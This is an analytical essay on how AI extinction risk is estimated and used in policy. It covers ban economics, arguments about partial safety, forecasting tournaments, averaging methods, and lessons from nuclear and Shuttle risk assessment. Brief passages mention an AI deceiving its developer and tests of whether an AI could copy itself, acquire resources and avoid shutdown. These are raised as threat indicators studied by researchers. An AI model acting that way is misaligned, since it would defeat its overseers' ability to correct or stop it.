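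A long ban would also deprive people of any medicines and other benefits the banned systems would have produced, and some people who might have lived would die.

### Whether a ban needs an estimate

States banned biological weapons without first agreeing on how likely the weapons were to cause a catastrophe. They could because the weapons have little peaceful use, so a ban gives up little even if the risk turns out to be small. The same reasoning supports keeping AI out of nuclear command. It doesn't settle whether to ban advanced AI in general, because that ban may give up very large benefits.

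A rough calculation shows how much depends on them. Jones values a person's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Suppose a ten-year ban costs people 2% of their consumption each year, or 0.2 years' worth in total. It is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

0.2 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.11%

If the ban costs 20% of consumption each year, the threshold rises to 1.1%. If a ban removes only half of the risk, the risk must be twice as high to justify it. The superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.05% per decade, which is too low to justify even the cheap ban. Ord's comes to about 1%, which justifies the cheap ban but not the expensive one. This calculation counts only people alive today, as Jones does, and assumes that the ban removes the risk for good. If the danger returns after ten years, the ban is worth much less, unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

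A ban can be justified without a precise estimate of the risk, but if it would have large downsides, there should be some reason to think the risk is above a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which a person can do without knowing where each molecule will go. If they are right, the case for a ban is the same whether the exact figure is 90% or 99%. Their conclusion depends on the argument for near-certainty, but someone who gives that argument only a 5% chance of being right still has a strong reason to consider a ban, though not to ignore its downsides.

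### Safety without a final solution

Some researchers think definitive prevention is the wrong goal because developers can't make a model safe once and then leave it alone. In a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a request for a persuasive email. The email might be used for marketing, or a criminal might add a link to a fake bank site. The model lacks the information to distinguish these uses because the harmful content is on the linked site. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email filters.

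Dalrymple and colleagues would agree that an output can't be judged safe on its own, which is why they want a world model. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example shows how much that world model would have to contain. Their argument is less persuasive about loss of control, because an AI model that tries to deceive its developer has a dangerous property whoever is using it, even if the harm it can do depends on the access people give it.

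In the essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside similarly conclude from the study of complex systems that no single technical fix is likely to be completely reliable. Like Leveson, they count people and organisations as parts of the system. They recommend working on several problems at once and judging each project by how much it reduces the risk, rather than rejecting any that wouldn't solve the whole problem. They also want researchers to avoid safety work that makes AI more capable in general, since it can add as much danger as it removes.

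Continual safety improvement fits a model in which risk keeps falling better than a one-time solution does. But it assumes that developers will keep improving safety faster than they add new dangers, which a company under pressure from competitors might not do.

### Whether partial safety can make things worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that incomplete safety measures may be worse than useless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind onlooker should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher, and she would then die when she fell instead of breaking a few bones.

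Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. They expect the first such failure to be worse if AI is more powerful at the time. Safety measures delay that failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so they shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this argument to sterilising surgical instruments, because those instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

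The argument assumes that failure is certain. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, there is about a 90% chance that catastrophe never comes. Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect this outcome optimists, and doubt them for several reasons. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, which limits how reliable it can be. Each improvement towards near-perfect safety is also harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, a brief lapse in defence could be disastrous. They therefore think the yearly risk will stop falling at some level above zero. They also think the potential damage will grow. If the yearly risk falls by 10% but the potential damage grows by 20%, the expected damage still rises by 8% a year, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

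These are reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they don't establish that a failure is certain. The damage can also only grow so far if extinction is the worst outcome. Once a climber is high enough that a fall would be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse, and chalk delays it. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum level of damage would limit the argument, though they suggest an AI could do worse than kill everyone.

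They consider two other replies. One is mitigation, which is like putting a net under the climber. They don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but think mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention and may delay failures too. They make an exception for measures like handles on the rock face, which help the climber up and let her slow her fall.

The other reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to count everything that happens, not just the first failure. AI's benefits might outweigh the disaster, or people might learn more from a larger first failure. Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits are too speculative to gamble on and that institutions may learn too slowly. They take another example more seriously, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first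 attack 15 times deadlier, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They answer that the later attacks may not be certain, because the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

That answer points to the real disagreement. Suppose that without a safety measure, a small failure kills 10,000 people, and there is a chance *c* that the shock leads governments to prevent a later one that would kill a million. With the measure, the small failure doesn't happen, and there is a chance *q* that safety work prevents the large one. The expected deaths are

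Without the measure: 10,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000,000

With the measure: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

The measure saves lives if *q* is greater than *c* − 0.01. If a small disaster would certainly stop AI development, the measure has to work more than 99% of the time. If governments would probably carry on after the disaster, even a mediocre safety measure is better than none. Cappelen and colleagues give no evidence that a disaster would prevent catastrophe more reliably than a safety measure, and relying on one means letting 10,000 people die when AI development might continue anyway.

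Their argument is more useful as a test for particular projects. A method that makes a model reliable enough to sell may work like chalk, because the sales help fund a more powerful model. A tested shutdown procedure is more like a rope. The foundation can ask whether each grant would also help developers build more dangerous systems sooner, which is close to the question Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. If failure were certain, the obvious remedy would be to stop developing more powerful AI, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

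## How accurate estimates of AI risk have been

Several of these arguments depend on whether the yearly risk is close to 1% or a small fraction of that. Nobody can check such a figure directly, but researchers can find out whether well-informed people agree on it and whether they were right about smaller questions whose answers are now known.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do both with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them over four stages, as Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. The institute paid prizes for persuasive explanations and scored the long-range forecasts by how well participants predicted one another's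 answers.

The tournament asked for whole-outcome probabilities. "Extinction" meant that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median answers:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
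| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is about 8 times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high.

Individual forecasts differed far more than the two medians. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum analysis of the tournament's data, gives all participants' answers as yearly risks. Converted to the total risk by 2100, the median is about 1%. One forecaster in twenty gave about one in a million or less, and one in twenty gave 37% or more. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero.

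Four months of debate barely reduced the participants' disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think than if the participants had been patiently weighing evidence. The explanation also assumes that people do this more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

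Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalls waiting more than a week for feedback and says they had forgotten the subject by the time it came. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts weren't a random sample even before that, so part of the gap between the groups may come from who signed up. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has worried about AI for years.

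A survey from March 2026 is an extreme example of the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the event, the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees was 70%, assuming AI development continues unimpeded. That figure reflects what the audience thought after hearing the argument, and is very little evidence of the size of the risk.

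The tournament scored people on how well they predicted others' answers, which doesn't show which camp's estimates of AI risk are more accurate. The best scorers were less worried, with a median for extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, but the second group had only five people. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

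### What the two camps disagree about

Superforecasters and experts disagree partly about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' median was a little over twice the superforecasters', down from about nine times in the original forecasts.

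In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to find out why. This study is the source of the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites, between 0.1% and 25%. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, a gap of about 170-fold. Both pairs of numbers are probabilities of the whole outcome, in this case an existential catastrophe by 2100.

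The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by about one percentage point. The two sides differed about the longer term and about how much evidence it takes to believe that something unprecedented will happen. The institute found little sign that they had misunderstood each other or that they expected very different things in the next ten years.

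The sceptics and the concerned group came much closer to agreeing when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Their median estimates were 30% and 40%, respectively, for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the study's more surprising results. It matters for priorities because someone who expects trouble in 300 years and someone who expects it in 20 could both want to fund research on AI safety, but only the second has much reason to support an immediate ban.

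### Forecasts that people can now check

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
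|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four misses shouldn't count as separate failures, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have made all of them. But in 2026 the institute reported that its panel of AI experts still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

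The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend.

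The superforecasters were slow to see what AI could do, but someone who corrects for that and accepts the rest of their reasoning should raise their 0.38% estimate only about fourfold. When they supposed that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, still well below the experts' 6% on the same assumption. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about what very capable AI would do to people, which the questions about test scores didn't measure.

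The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short run were more or less worried about long-term catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero. Funders therefore can't use forecasting records to decide which side to back, at least until the next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

### Being right about capability and being right about harm

To estimate deaths from a benchmark score, a forecaster has to judge who will use the model, whether its help works outside the test, and how other people will respond. Errors in these judgments can go in the opposite direction from errors in the score itself.

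The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, described earlier, is a rare case where this happened. Before its results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate for novices with AI, while the actual rate was 5.2%. For novices with only the internet, the median forecast was 12% and the actual rate was 6.6%.

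Earlier forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores, but a new group overestimated how much it would help in practice. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the novices with AI, compared with the superforecasters' 16%. The groups were small enough that this ranking could easily be partly luck, but the overestimates count against the idea that forecasters can correct for past mistakes about AI by raising every number.

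Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that an outbreak caused by people would kill at least 100,000 or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. The respondents who had predicted the trial best gave 0.18%, but estimates within each group varied so much that this difference means little. Respondents had been wrong about AI's help by a factor of five, but learning this hardly changed their view of the danger. Of the 65 who learned the results, 30 kept their estimate the same, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

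That may be reasonable. An outbreak can come from a laboratory accident or from a trained scientist who needs no help, and AI that is better at helping novices wouldn't change either risk. The respondents did think the trial was relevant. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. By their estimates, then, a tenfold increase in novices' success would raise the risk about fourfold.

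### A test of conditional estimates

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute's larger study of AI and epidemics, is the best evidence so far on whether estimates can help people choose safeguards. It collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% with two safeguards in place, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and protections on the AI models themselves.

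These numbers are far more useful to a government than p(doom), because they are about something it could do. The safeguards together remove 1.1 percentage points of risk. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is

0.011 × 100,000 = 1,100 deaths

avoided in an average year. If every figure is ten times too high, the safeguards still avoid 110. A government that knows what the two measures cost can work out whether 110 would be enough.

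However, the experts were badly wrong about when AI would gain this ability. Most expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute's follow-up testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who used the 0.3% as a forecast for the coming years was relying on conditions that no longer held. The conditional estimate held up better because using it did not require knowing the date. A government could have decided in advance to require screening once a model passed the test.

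A later survey gives reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate. If the experts had meant it, people asked about the same danger after April 2025 should have given an answer nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey later that year, and their respondents said 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the respondents were different people and the 1.5% estimate assumed other abilities besides passing the troubleshooting test. But the later survey defined an outbreak more broadly, which should have raised its estimate. The likeliest explanation is that a conditional question makes people concentrate on the condition, in this case what an AI virologist could do. By the time of the later survey, such an AI existed and respondents could see that no epidemic had followed.

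If AI adds much less than 1.2 points, protections on AI models also prevent much less, but DNA screening keeps more of its value because it can also stop people who never used AI. The study therefore supports screening more strongly than model protections, although its headline figure of 0.4% doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### How the choice of method changes the number

Even when people's opinions stay the same, an analyst can get very different answers by combining them differently. Suppose one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, is

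(0.1% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 5.05%

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is

√(0.1% × 10%) = 1%

The arithmetic mean is the right one for a funder who thinks each expert has an even chance of being exactly right, because it then equals the chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean suits a funder who thinks both experts are making noisy guesses at the same number, because it treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors. However, a very low estimate can reduce the geometric mean greatly, and an estimate of zero makes it zero. If the first expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.03%.

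*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines many people's estimates for the steps on a path to AI catastrophe and reports 1.6% as the geometric mean of the results. Its point is that a single average hides how uneven the possibilities are, since the risk is low in most of the combinations and very high in a few. But 1.6% describes a typical combination, and a funder has to allow for the high-risk ones. For example, three invented results of 0.1%, 1.6% and 25.6% also have a geometric mean of 1.6%, but their arithmetic mean is 9.1%. Almost all of that 9.1% comes from the worst case, which is also where safety work is most needed.

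The difference is even larger in the tournament's data, where the arithmetic mean of the yearly risk of extinction from AI is 0.12% and the geometric mean is 0.0055%, about 22 times lower. The analyst had to discard the seven answers of zero to calculate the geometric mean.

Multiplying steps creates problems of its own. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. There may be a scientific barrier to very powerful AI, or people may ban it, or its goals may not lead it to destroy us, or people may be able to detect and disable systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure. If each is 50%, the result is

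0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If each of the four protections has a 90% chance of failing, the total risk is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 0.01%. People who disagree moderately about each protection will therefore disagree greatly about the total risk.

*What Are the Odds?*, a reply published the same year, argues that someone with no idea which protection will hold should arrive at a higher figure than this multiplication suggests, because of how the protections are related. For example, humanity survives in four of the possible endings and doesn't in one, so a person who treats all five as equally likely gets 20% instead of 6.25%. Both figures are meant to express complete ignorance, and neither is based on evidence. The reply adds that people may have left out possible actions or states of the world, which multiplying the listed protections can't account for.

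Multiplying probabilities also gives too low a result when the steps share causes, as it does for layers of safeguards. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the contest into stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, probably because what helped him in the early stages also helped him in the later ones. Similarly, a race between companies that defeats a ban might also leave too little time to make an AI's goals safe.

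The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the organisers gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

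titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. People mostly meet percentages between 1 and 99, and mostly meet "1 in X" when they read about lotteries and lightning. Since the follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, nobody can say which did more. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to small probabilities. This seems likely. But an effect of 600,000 could shrink a thousandfold and still be larger than the whole gap between sceptics and believers, and the discussion turned up no test of it on experts.

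### Which rankings survive

A spread this wide rules out some uses of the estimates but not others. The forum analysis of the tournament gives yearly extinction risks from both nuclear war and AI, so it shows how changing the method affects a comparison of the two.

| How the answers are combined | AI, per year | Nuclear war, per year | AI as a multiple of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 6 |
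| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 6 |

The choice of average changes each risk estimate about 22-fold, but the estimate for AI stays between 6 and 10 times as high as the one for nuclear war because both move together. The AI estimate is also at least 14 times as high as the one for natural disasters, such as asteroids and volcanoes, under all three averages. Temperament also seems to raise or lower a person's estimates together, since the institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

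Whether AI ranks above nuclear war depends on what counts as a disaster. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI. A funder who cares mainly about extinction and one who cares about any enormous loss of life could therefore rank the two risks in opposite orders using the same forecasts. AI's lead over engineered pandemics also varies, from 38-fold in the superforecasters' medians for extinction to less than threefold in their medians for catastrophe. The smaller lead is as unreliable as the one in Ord's figures.

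Estimates of AI risk are least useful for decisions that depend on the absolute level of risk. By Jones's approximate rule, spending on AI safety is worthwhile only if the risk over the coming decade is above about a third of 1%. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the arithmetic mean of the tournament's forecasts is about 1.2% per decade, well above that threshold, while the geometric mean is about 0.05%, well below it. The same forecasts therefore justify either a large national programme or no spending, depending on an averaging rule that most readers of the result would not notice.

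The forecasters agreed much more about where extra money should go. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the dangers, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when the institute asked, after the tournament, how they would divide $50 billion if nobody had spent anything yet. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters thought AI was the smaller problem but the more neglected one. The forecasters' answers date from 2022, when far less money went to AI safety, so they are weak evidence of what extra money would do now.

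## What nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation show about numerical risk assessment

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but engineers have been estimating the chance of other rare disasters for half a century, and some of those disasters have happened. Engineers calculate these estimates, called probabilistic risk assessments, from the failure rates of parts and steps, and SaferAI adapted the method for its cyberattack models. People who favour risk estimates for AI cite nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation as industries that used such estimates to become safer. Their critics reply that engineers in those industries had data that AI researchers lack.

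### Reactors before the numbers

The nuclear industry started without such estimates. In the late 1940s an American government committee led by the physicist Edward Teller worried about the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons. Nobody could say how likely an accident was, so the committee proposed keeping people away from each reactor by a distance that depended only on its power:

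distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The rule required a 5-mile radius around a 250-megawatt reactor. *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Bartel, 2016), reports that this soon proved unworkable even at remote Hanford, where the circles extended past the edge of the site. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran the reactors, for foolproof safety devices, but the company never found any.

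Early attempts to calculate the risk also failed. General Electric started in 1953 and realised within eight months that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both reactors and statistics. It kept studying how often individual parts fail, hoping to combine the results into a full model, but its staff admitted in 1964 that they hadn't succeeded. In the 1960s a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion. If the lower figure were right, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials blamed the error largely on failures with a common cause, such as one bad maintenance routine that disables two pumps at once.

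### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to try again. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited him, wondered whether they dared attempt such a study before they knew how to do one.

Rasmussen's team had little experience to go on. American commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and no core had melted. If the yearly chance of an accident is *p*, the chance of none in *n* years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So after *n* years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is about 3/n:

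3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

The operating record of nuclear reactors couldn't rule out a meltdown risk of 1.5% per reactor per year, which would mean an average of three meltdowns every two years across 100 reactors. Analysts therefore calculated the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) explains the method using the example of a broken cooling pipe. An event tree starts with the break and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. In this small version with invented numbers, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the power supply fails 0.2% of the time, and emergency cooling fails 1% of the time even when it has power.

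| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Yearly chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | About 1 in 1,000 | The core survives |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | About 1 in 100,000 | The core melts |
| Power fails, so cooling fails too | 0.001 × 0.002 | 1 in 500,000 | The core melts |

The last two rows add up to a yearly chance of about 1 in 83,000. The 0.2% comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. In the study's example, the power supply fails if either the main current or the current that controls it fails. Each has a 0.1% chance of failing, so the chance that the power supply fails is about 0.2%.

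The third row contains the kind of common cause that earlier analysts had been unable to handle. Cooling pumps need electricity, so a power failure disables them too. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent would multiply by another 1% and get 1 in 50 million for this row, which is a hundred times too low.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1-in-200 chance each year with 100 reactors running. It said its probabilities could be five times too high or too low. Its summary compared the risk from reactors with more familiar risks, and said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

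The most useful finding by Rasmussen's team was that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than people had thought. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which quickly lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can flood the core with water. In a small leak the pressure stays high, so operators need different pumps.

### The Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

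After complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) said in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, and couldn't say by how much. The team had too little data on many parts and hadn't dealt properly with failures with a common cause. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make the estimate too high.

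Even analysts who thought the study too pessimistic agreed that it understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too narrow.

Lewis and colleagues still wanted the NRC to use the method more. Where data were scarce, they advised analysts to map the ways an accident could unfold, give upper and lower limits where they could, and resist pressure to put numbers on the rest. They also complained that the NRC's research and rules took too little account of small leaks and human error.

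In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and was leaking coolant, but the control panel misled the operators about it, and they turned off pumps the reactor needed.

Rasmussen's team hadn't predicted that sequence, and had studied a reactor of a different design. But they had identified the right type of accident, and had correctly expected the containment building to hold in most of the radioactivity. Bartel's account may reflect hindsight, since it is the NRC's own history and relies heavily on Budnitz, who later ran the agency's research. However, Lewis and colleagues had published their complaint about small leaks six months before the accident. The study's greatest success was therefore its judgement about which accidents mattered most, although few experts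 trusted its estimate of the overall probability.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

By 2012 there had been three severe accidents at civilian nuclear plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank, says that two of them released large amounts of radiation, or about one major release per 7,500 reactor-years, which implies about 15,000 reactor-years in total. The accident rate depends on which events an analyst counts.

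| Unit of counting | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a major release | 2 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Severe accidents | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors with melted cores | 5 | 1 in 3,000 |

At Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of core-melt accidents worldwide in that time is 0.75, and the chance of three or more is only about 4%. But at the top of his stated range, 1 in 4,000, the expected number is 3.75. His central estimate therefore seems too low, though perhaps not by more than the factor of five he allowed.

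People disagree about which accidents belong in this comparison. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting them separately treats one event as three. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design from the American reactors in the study. Leaving it out reduces the count to two accidents, and chance would produce at least that many roughly 15% of the time.

The study's main calculation covered only failures that began inside a plant running at full power, so defenders of the estimate can also exclude Fukushima. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it does little to justify using the estimate to guide policy, because people living near a reactor need to know the total risk, including the risk from floods.

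Critics can make the record look worse by counting more accidents. Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*, a repost of a press report, describes a count that includes reactor types no longer in commercial use. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* counts accidents by cost instead of by their rating on the official international scale, and gets more than three times as many. The larger count helps estimate how often expensive accidents happen, but it can't be used to test a prediction about core meltdowns.

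Risk estimates for safer reactors are even harder to check. The Carnegie Endowment reports that an international safety group expects best practice to make major releases about 15 times rarer, or about one every 112,500 reactor-years. Showing this from experience alone would require the world's roughly 400 reactors to run for more than 800 years without a major release.

### Informed by numbers but not based on them

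American regulators now use these calculations, but not as the only basis for their decisions. In 1995 the NRC said its staff should use probabilistic risk assessment to complement its fixed engineering rules and defence in depth, wherever the methods and data are good enough. In 1999 it called this approach "risk-informed", to distinguish it from "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions would depend on the calculated risk alone.

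Suppose a power company wants to test a backup pump every six months instead of every three. Its engineers calculate how much this would raise the chance of a core melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse if the increase is large, but even if it is tiny, the company still has to show that the plant would meet the fixed rules, that other safeguards would work if the pump failed, and that staff would notice if the pump became less reliable.

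The fixed rules come from deterministic analysis, in which engineers show that a reactor can survive a set list of accidents under pessimistic assumptions. For example, a pipe breaks just as a safety system suffers its worst single failure. The design passes or fails, however unlikely the accident is. The two methods catch different mistakes. The calculation showed that the rules of the early 1970s gave too little weight to small leaks. But a company can't use an optimistic calculation to justify removing a safeguard that the rules require.

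### The Space Shuttle

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s but began to abandon them because the results were so uncertain. After the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

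He blamed the gap on how managers interpreted warnings. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. The Shuttles had come back safely, so managers treated the damage as acceptable instead of as a sign that the seals weren't working as designed.

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight, so it could neither support nor refute the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The loss on the 25th flight was strong evidence against that figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is right, but 0.025% if the managers' is. When NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in a loss, or about 1 in 68.

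Spaceflight is still much riskier than most industries, even by its official limits. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, gives NASA's current limit as a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. It puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. That rate includes older spacecraft, so it doesn't prove that new ones exceed the limit. But the Shuttle's history is a good reason to ask who produced an estimate and whether they wanted the launch to go ahead.

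### One failure in a billion hours

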